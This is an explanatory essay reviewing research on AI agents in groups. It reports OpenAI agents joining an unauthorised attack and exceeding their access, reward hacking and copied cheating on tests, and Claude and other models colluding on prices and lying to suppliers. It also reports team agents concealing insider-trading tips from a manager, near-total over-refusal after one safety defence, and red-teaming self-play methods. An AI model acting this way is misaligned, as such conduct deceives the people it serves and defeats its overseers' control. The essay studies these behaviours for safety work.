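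Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined the July events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in.

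The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of a cooperative habit. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had taken on work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

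The 90% figure covers only agents that reached the board, though, and they were not typical. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never reached it, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The remaining 10% did not necessarily refuse. They may have been busy with something else or run out of time, and Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

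The outside investigation also doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of where the habit came from. It didn't cover the incidents during training, and the three researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. Their report does provide independent evidence that the agents were eager to cooperate, as OpenAI's explanation would predict.

### Other causes of the break-in

Reward hacking was one of several other things that pushed the agents towards misbehaviour. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model. In one case, the model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training rewarded it. A model that had learned to look for answers this way might well have looked for them on a message board too.

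The cybersecurity test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents seem to have rarely looked for help when they could do the work honestly.

Persistence made this worse. The model seldom gave up, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. An agent that works long enough on a task it can't do will eventually try options it would otherwise have ignored.

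OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later tested how readily a model would compromise systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. So even a strongly trained habit may almost vanish in another setting. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how the same model will behave under bare research instructions.

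These causes explain why the agents wanted to cheat, but they don't explain as well why some risked their own scores to help one another. A persistent agent might still think of asking its neighbours for help, since language models are trained on many accounts of people doing so. Cooperative training seems most useful for explaining why some agents made sacrifices and why newcomers joined so quickly.

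Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. He thinks Anthropic probably uses subagent training too, but this is unconfirmed. If Mythos 5 had no such training, something else would have to explain its behaviour, and perhaps the behaviour at OpenAI as well.

Anderson would be less worried if subagent training were the main cause, because developers can change one kind of training fairly easily. If models instead learn from reinforcement learning in general that other agents are useful for achieving their goals, that strategy could come back with almost any demanding task.

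### Claude and the vending machines

Claude lied and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, which may be a case of habits carrying over from competition. In the Arena, a test run by Andon Labs, several models operate vending machines at the same location and can message one another. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and one machine and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. Anthropic blamed Claude's conduct on a mixture of training in business skills and training to resist adversarial agents.

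Anderson slightly overstates the change in saying that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also earned less money, so the omitted training may have taught useful business skills along with dishonest ones.

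Some of the behaviour then returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, which gave it more opportunities to collude. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana* (Miranda, 2026), a Spanish news report, describes Claude Opus 5 forming cartels, lying to suppliers and betraying other AI systems. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers.

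| Claude model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Lied to a supplier about a rival offer |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Lied to suppliers |
| Opus 5.5 | No | Invented price histories for suppliers |

The lies may have returned because Anthropic brought back some of the earlier training, or because stronger models arrive at the same tactics without it. Models may not need training against competitors to learn to lie to suppliers, since the solo game has suppliers too.

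Other companies' models behave in similar ways. A Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes a game between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then dropped its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water the next day and accused Sol of manipulation, but told Sol it wouldn't report the scheme to head office. After Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to head office and demanded a penalty.

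The game encourages this. At $2.15, each bottle brings in 65 cents of profit, so if three sellers share the customers equally, each earns an average of about 22 cents per bottle sold at the location. A seller that drops to $2.14 and takes all the customers earns 64 cents, almost three times as much. The agreement is therefore a social dilemma, like the one the two price-fixing shops face. A model that has never trained against competitors could still work this out from the instruction to make money.

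These models look very different in safety tests in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. The contrast is even sharper for Opus 5.5, which made up figures to get a better price in the vending business. In Vaid's experiments on copied cheating, the same model saw a teammate's cheat accepted 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of cheating. Honesty in programming evidently doesn't guarantee honesty in bargaining, so a habit of lying in business games may not carry over to programming either.

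The change in Opus 4.8 may also have had a drawback outside business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it was much more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent, but somewhat easier to mislead with instructions hidden in the material it read. Training to resist adversarial agents may have protected Opus 4.7 from such instructions, but this is only a guess because the two versions also differ in other ways.

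Anthropic could find out which of the two kinds of training caused the lies by training four copies of one model: one with both kinds, one with only business training, one with only resistance training, and one with neither. Suppose the copy with both lied in 40% of games, each copy with one kind lied in 10%, and the copy with neither lied in 5%. Most of the lying would then come from combining the two, and the company could keep either kind alone with much less lying.

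### Changes that come from the group

A model can behave worse in a group even if it learned nothing from other agents in training. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same models. Some teams advised businesses as consultants, in situations based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. Others wrote software that had to balance a business goal against an ethical one. Across 12 tasks, the teams consistently did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than the single agents.

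The largest gaps were in the consulting work. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in poor areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

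The difference came partly from the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting profits, focused on those jobs and lost sight of the whole plan. When one agent raised an ethical concern, others sometimes ignored its emails or left it out of later conversations. An agent working alone could not leave the problem to a colleague.

However, the size of the gap depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent work, showed much smaller gaps on the consulting tasks. Models from other companies also showed smaller gaps, but they started from a lower ethical score. Training can therefore change a group effect even when the effect can't be seen in a single agent.

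Groups can also do badly when the agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday situations such as sharing a computing budget or ordering food for a group. In all four of their settings, users got worse results when each had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing a food order fixed more failed orders than simply trying again, so part of the problem was poor coordination rather than bad motives.

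Skills from subagent training may not carry over well to other settings. Anthropic observes that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. An agent that directs subagents mostly practises giving instructions, which may teach it little about coordinating a shared food order with another person's agent.

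### Habits that last only as long as a conversation

Copied behaviour can look like a lasting habit when it is only a response to what an agent has recently read. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, probably because the earlier cheat was still in the conversation. A further experiment supports this explanation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

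In a larger experiment, Vaid set up 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule, so a copied habit can evidently spread through a large group without carrying over to the next task.

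Some of what looked like a group effect came from the instructions. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% of those in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 did. Comparing groups with individuals can therefore mislead researchers if the instructions differ even slightly.

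The agents seem to have taken acceptance of a cheat to mean that cheating was allowed. Vaid trained a probe to detect this idea in the internal activity of a small open model, with 0 set to working alone and 1 to an explicit statement that cheating was permitted. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.35 for those that saw the same cheat without a label, although the margins of error overlap.

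This is consistent with the finding that permission during training limits the spread of misbehaviour. Permission makes an agent more likely to cheat on the task in front of it, but it also makes training less likely to link the cheating with malice. MacDiarmid's model likewise kept cheating after the researchers had excused the cheating. Developers who use permission to contain a bad habit should therefore keep that permission out of the instructions for real work.

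Another large group responded quite differently to cheating. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could talk on a bulletin board, send private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating. They solved 37 conjectures honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and the trick for exploiting it spread through the library in 27 minutes.

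In the end, 14% of DeepMind's agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the others' work, filed complaints or joined a boycott. At OpenAI, nearly all the agents that were active on the message board while the attack was accelerating joined in. Agents therefore don't always follow their peers, but the comparison can't establish which company's training was better. DeepMind's agents had an official way to work together and an explicit rule against cheating, and they could solve many of their problems honestly. OpenAI's agents had mostly come to the board because they were stuck.

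### Separating the two effects

Suppose a model trained alone misbehaves in 2% of tests when alone and 20% when in a group, while a matched copy trained among other agents misbehaves in 3% when alone and 50% when in a group. The gap between the first model alone and the second in a group is 48 percentage points. Of these, 18 come from putting either model in a group, 1 comes from social training that has an effect even when the model is alone, and 29 appear only when the socially trained model is in a group. Someone who compared only those two results could wrongly attribute all 48 points to social training.

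OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker evidence than this for their explanations. OpenAI looked back over the training of one model, and the change at Anthropic came with a new version that also differed in other ways. OpenAI could train a second copy without the collaboration tool but with the same reward hacks, impossible tasks and pressure to persist. It could then put both copies into separate tasks with a shared software store and see which left notes for others.

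Such a test would have to include groups. In the example above, a company that tested its socially trained model only in isolation would see misbehaviour rise from 2% to 3% and would probably conclude that the training was safe.

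## Using multi-agent training to align models

Some researchers train models among other agents to make the models safer. Their results give more direct evidence than any argument can on whether social training makes models easier to align. But some of the most promising results come from methods that turn out not to involve social training.

### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The method applies Jaques's argument that safety training should account for users adapting.

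The attacker starts with a plain request and rewrites it, either disguising a harmful request as innocent or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten version and replies. A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

Suppose each part of the reward is worth one point. The defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It gains another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. It therefore loses 2 points for giving a harmful answer to a harmful request and earns 2 for refusing. For a harmless request, it earns 2 for answering properly and 0 for refusing. The attacker receives the negative of each score, plus a small reward for keeping the intent of the original request, so that the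 defender keeps seeing both harmful and harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues prove the guarantee that Jaques describes for a simplified game, in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and up to 1 for a good safe answer. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to any prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it doesn't give an unsafe reply to any prompt.

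The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, that the judge is reliable, and that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models don't meet the last assumption, because they choose their words partly at random. When replies vary, the proof applies only to the defender's average score on a prompt, so some replies can still be unsafe. Suppose a defender answers a prompt well two thirds of the time, scoring 0.5, and unsafely one third of the time, scoring −1. Its average score is 0. An attacker that already holds the defender to an average of 0 with another prompt gains nothing by switching to this one, so the unsafe replies can persist at equilibrium. Scoring every safe reply 0 would fix this, but training would then no longer reward the defender for being helpful.

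In practice, the method worked fairly well. The researchers compared it with ordinary safety training, in which a copy of the same model learned to resist a fixed set of attacks. This is close to the matched comparison needed to settle the dispute over social training. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from four collections. Both trained copies also practised on ordinary conversations to maintain the quality of their answers.

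| Collection | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play training did better than training on fixed attacks on three of the four collections. It made the model slightly less helpful, with the model answering 96.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 98.8% after training on fixed attacks. Self-play also uses about 50% more training samples, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

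The learning opponent probably helped by keeping the attacks varied. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%.

### When the players never reach equilibrium

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways training can miss the equilibrium. The attacker may settle on a few tricks that work, so the defender practises against only those. Or the defender may forget how to resist old attacks once the attacker stops using them.

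MAGIC is a similar method that uses separate networks for the attacker and defender. Its attacker got harmful answers from four unfamiliar models 33% of the time before training, 44% halfway through, and only 14% by the end. Beating such an attacker doesn't necessarily mean the defender is hard to attack.

Yu and colleagues responded by sorting attacks into 120 types, based on the kind of harm and the style of the request, and giving the attacker extra reward for trying types it had neglected. They also stored successful attacks and kept training the defender on them, with more practice on those that still seemed dangerous. With these changes, the attacker's success rate against unfamiliar models kept rising, to 68%, and the defender became more robust than MAGIC's on most tests.

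All this training used single messages. The X-Teaming test instead spreads each attack over a whole conversation and allows ten tries at each harmful request. In the *DACE* comparison, it succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 89.9% after Self-RedTeam and 79.1% after DACE. When Liu and colleagues ran their own test of the same model, the rate fell from 88% to 80%. The training therefore carries over to conversations, which it never covered, but the attacks still succeed on most requests.

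### Who decides what is safe

Errors by the judge cause a different problem that would remain even at equilibrium. If the judge overlooks some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it, so neither player has a reason to expose the error. If the judge mistakes some kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, the attacker is rewarded for provoking it, and the defender learns to refuse requests it should accept.

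Liu and colleagues checked for overfitting to one judge by training with a second judge and scoring the results with the first, and the gains persisted. Two judges can still miss the same problems, particularly if they learned from similar examples. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another zero-sum method, in which the judge is given written rules about prohibited uses. People can at least inspect those rules, though the defender still learns from the judge's interpretation of them.

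In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using a zero-sum reward. An attacker can win a zero-sum game by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker only when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. They also use separate networks for the attacker and defender, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe.

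On Qwen2.5-7B, their method cut the success of WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 69.6% to 8.5%. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | WildJailbreak success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 16.6% |
| Judge scores replies singly instead of comparing two | 30.8% |
| Newest versions of the models write the practice examples, instead of an average of recent ones | 49.5% |

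The learning attacker helped, but the judge's method of comparison and a technical choice about stability each mattered more. This is fairly direct evidence, at least in one small model, that rewards matter more than the presence of other agents.

Paulus and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B with Self-RedTeam's public code. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 29.9 to 13.1. Liu and colleagues had found a much smaller drop, from 24.7 to 21.4. Paulus and colleagues' own method maintained the score, but their Llama defender answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%. It did slightly better than before on a second test of this kind.

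These tests all concern harmful answers to users, so they give little evidence about whether the defender would be honest about its own work or accept a correction halfway through a long task.

### Agents that report one another

Having a judge check every action would be expensive in a large population of agents, so in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt let the agents watch one another. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Designers wrote the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report violations, and the platform could remove offenders, who then earned nothing for the rest of the game.

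Half the agents were bad. Some were told to win at all costs, and others were fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, neither of which was related to the games. At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. Fine-tuned bad agents soon filed false reports against competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot games the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly real offences, probably because a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone.

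Having a small model check each report helped. Removing agents whose reports failed the check deterred abuse too, but it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. The most consistent system gave each agent a reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is its number of valid reports, f its number of false ones and k sets the severity of the penalty. Each further false report costs more than the last. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With k = 3, an agent that has filed six valid and six false reports drops to 8/72, or about 0.11. If every report counted equally, it would still have 8/15, or 0.53, and could keep mixing lies with true reports.

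This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of game and bad agent. However, the more sophisticated the misconduct, the more likely the system is to discount the agent that noticed it, which is a weakness for oversight. If an honest agent reports a subtle deception and the checking model misses it, the agent's reputation falls from 2/3 to 1/3 (with k = 3), and its next report is no longer enough to trigger a check by itself.

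The platform never updated any agent's network, so this is a way to govern agents rather than to train them. A developer could turn removal into lost reward during training, as researchers did with sanctions in simple berry games. The agents would then learn to avoid being reported, but they could do so by behaving well, hiding violations or getting their rivals removed first. A developer couldn't tell which from the reports alone.

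### Honesty lessons for a team of traders

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether honesty training still works when a model joins a team. Their agents manage a simulated investment portfolio and receive a private tip about a coming merger. Trading on the tip would be insider trading. After the trade, the agents report their reasons to a manager, who asks directly whether they knew about the merger beforehand. The agents have no instructions to use the tip or to hide it.

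The researchers either gave the whole job to a single agent or divided it among three. In the team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one decided on the trade and wrote the report. The researchers tested seven open models under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They call the deception persistent if the agents hid the tip when reporting the trade and kept hiding it when the manager asked.

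| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip, before honesty training | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Persistent deception, before honesty training | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Persistent deception, after honesty examples | 16% | 30% |
| Persistent deception, after PACT | 6% | 15% |

The gap between the columns comes from working in a group, since none of the models had trained in teams for this task. The division of labour may explain part of it. One team member's job was to pass on private as well as public information, so the agent that made the trade received the tip as a colleague's contribution.

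PACT, the researchers' training method, uses general examples of honesty, with no teams or trading. In these examples, a model discloses a harmful instruction or admits to an earlier lie. A small model learns from them and becomes the teacher. The student, often a much larger model, learns from the same examples and then writes its own answers to further prompts. At each step, training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities for the next token and the teacher's. Developers also use this measure to limit language drift. Suppose the next token can only begin a denial or an admission. If the student gives the denial a 90% chance and the teacher gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76, and it falls to 0 if they agree. Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct it at points the student actually reaches, such as the middle of an evasive answer.

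The most striking result, a fall in teams' persistent deception from 80% to 3%, comes from one condition, in which the agents had ethical instructions but were under what the researchers call existential pressure. Across all four sets of instructions, the rate under that pressure fell from 87% to 28%. PACT also didn't always improve on the honesty examples alone. When one small model worked in a team with a high risk of detection, it traded on the tip in 20% of runs after PACT, compared with 15% after the examples alone.

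This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to new tasks, because the insider-trading task was not part of the training. But the honesty examples seem to have worked mainly by preventing the trade. They cut the share of teams that traded on the tip from 68% to 37%. Among teams that still traded, the share that kept up the deception fell only from 91% to about 81%. PACT lowered deception rates for both teams and single agents, but teams still deceived more than twice as often.

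The result also weakens the case for social training, since a model practising alone learned honesty that mostly carried over to a group. It is less clear whether that honesty would last through further training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models that first learned from demonstrations of honest persuasion quickly went back to misleading tactics when they were then trained for results alone. When the researchers instead put guidance in the prompt, a model identified in its reasoning which tactics the guidance ruled out, but used them anyway. Developers who teach honesty first and then reward only success may lose much of that honesty.

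### Learning to reach agreement

Some researchers want agents to teach one another values through conversation. In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues built a simulated society in which language models answered questions, received ratings and criticism from other models, and revised their answers. The researchers then trained a model on records of these interactions.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used training to improve the conversation between two models. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B a dilemma and opposing priorities, such as cutting costs and raising quality. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. The copies had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. One copy learned, while the other stayed fixed until the next update. A judge model scored the final plan from 0 to 5, and a failure to agree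 scored 0.

The judge scored what the researchers call Collective Agency, rather than obedience or honesty. Collective Agency combines knowledge, benevolence, vitality and power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions). This differs from alignment in the usual sense. A model that values expanding its own power and everyone else's could have reasons to resist correction.

During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. On new dilemmas, another judge preferred the negotiating model's solutions to those of a model trained alone in 68% to 73% of comparisons, depending on how the models chose their words. But on open-ended questions without a negotiation, the negotiating model won only 38% to 40% of comparisons on Collective Agency.

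Each model therefore did best on the kind of question it had practised. The model trained alone had never practised on these dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a partner from that of practising on the dilemmas. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the parts of their method separately, and that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

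Scoring disagreement as zero makes that worry worse. If one agent has to follow a safety protocol and the other tries to improvise, even a poor compromise scores 1, which is more than they get if the first agent refuses to compromise. If a model learned to compromise too broadly, other agents could easily talk it out of following its instructions.

### Distrusting peers without ignoring people

OpenAI wants to train for nearly the opposite. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to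 stop a transfer of private data.

OpenAI is building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others to teach them to stay within their original task even when they meet persuasive agents or find exposed passwords. It has also expanded the rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It had published no results by late August 2026, so nobody outside the company can say whether the lessons carry over to situations unlike those in training.

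Anderson's warning about competitive training applies here too, because a model that learns to resist other agents may also resist its developers. Safety training has made a model resist too broadly before. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, it stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests the model answered in one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

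The mix of training examples probably matters a great deal. Suppose 95 of every 100 instructions that arrive during a task come from agents with no authority. A model that ignores every instruction is right 95% of the time, so it gains little by learning to recognise a genuine correction. If half the instructions are genuine, the same model is right only half the time. Self-RedTeam uses harmless requests for the same purpose, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

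None of these projects was designed to measure whether a model that has learned to resist its peers still accepts correction from people. A test could send the trained model the same order to stop from its developer, from an impostor and from another agent relaying a real order, and count how often it obeys each. The relayed order is the hardest case, because in a large team a person's instructions may reach most agents only through other agents. A separate channel for human orders would help, provided that agents can't write to it. That may be hard to ensure, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July.
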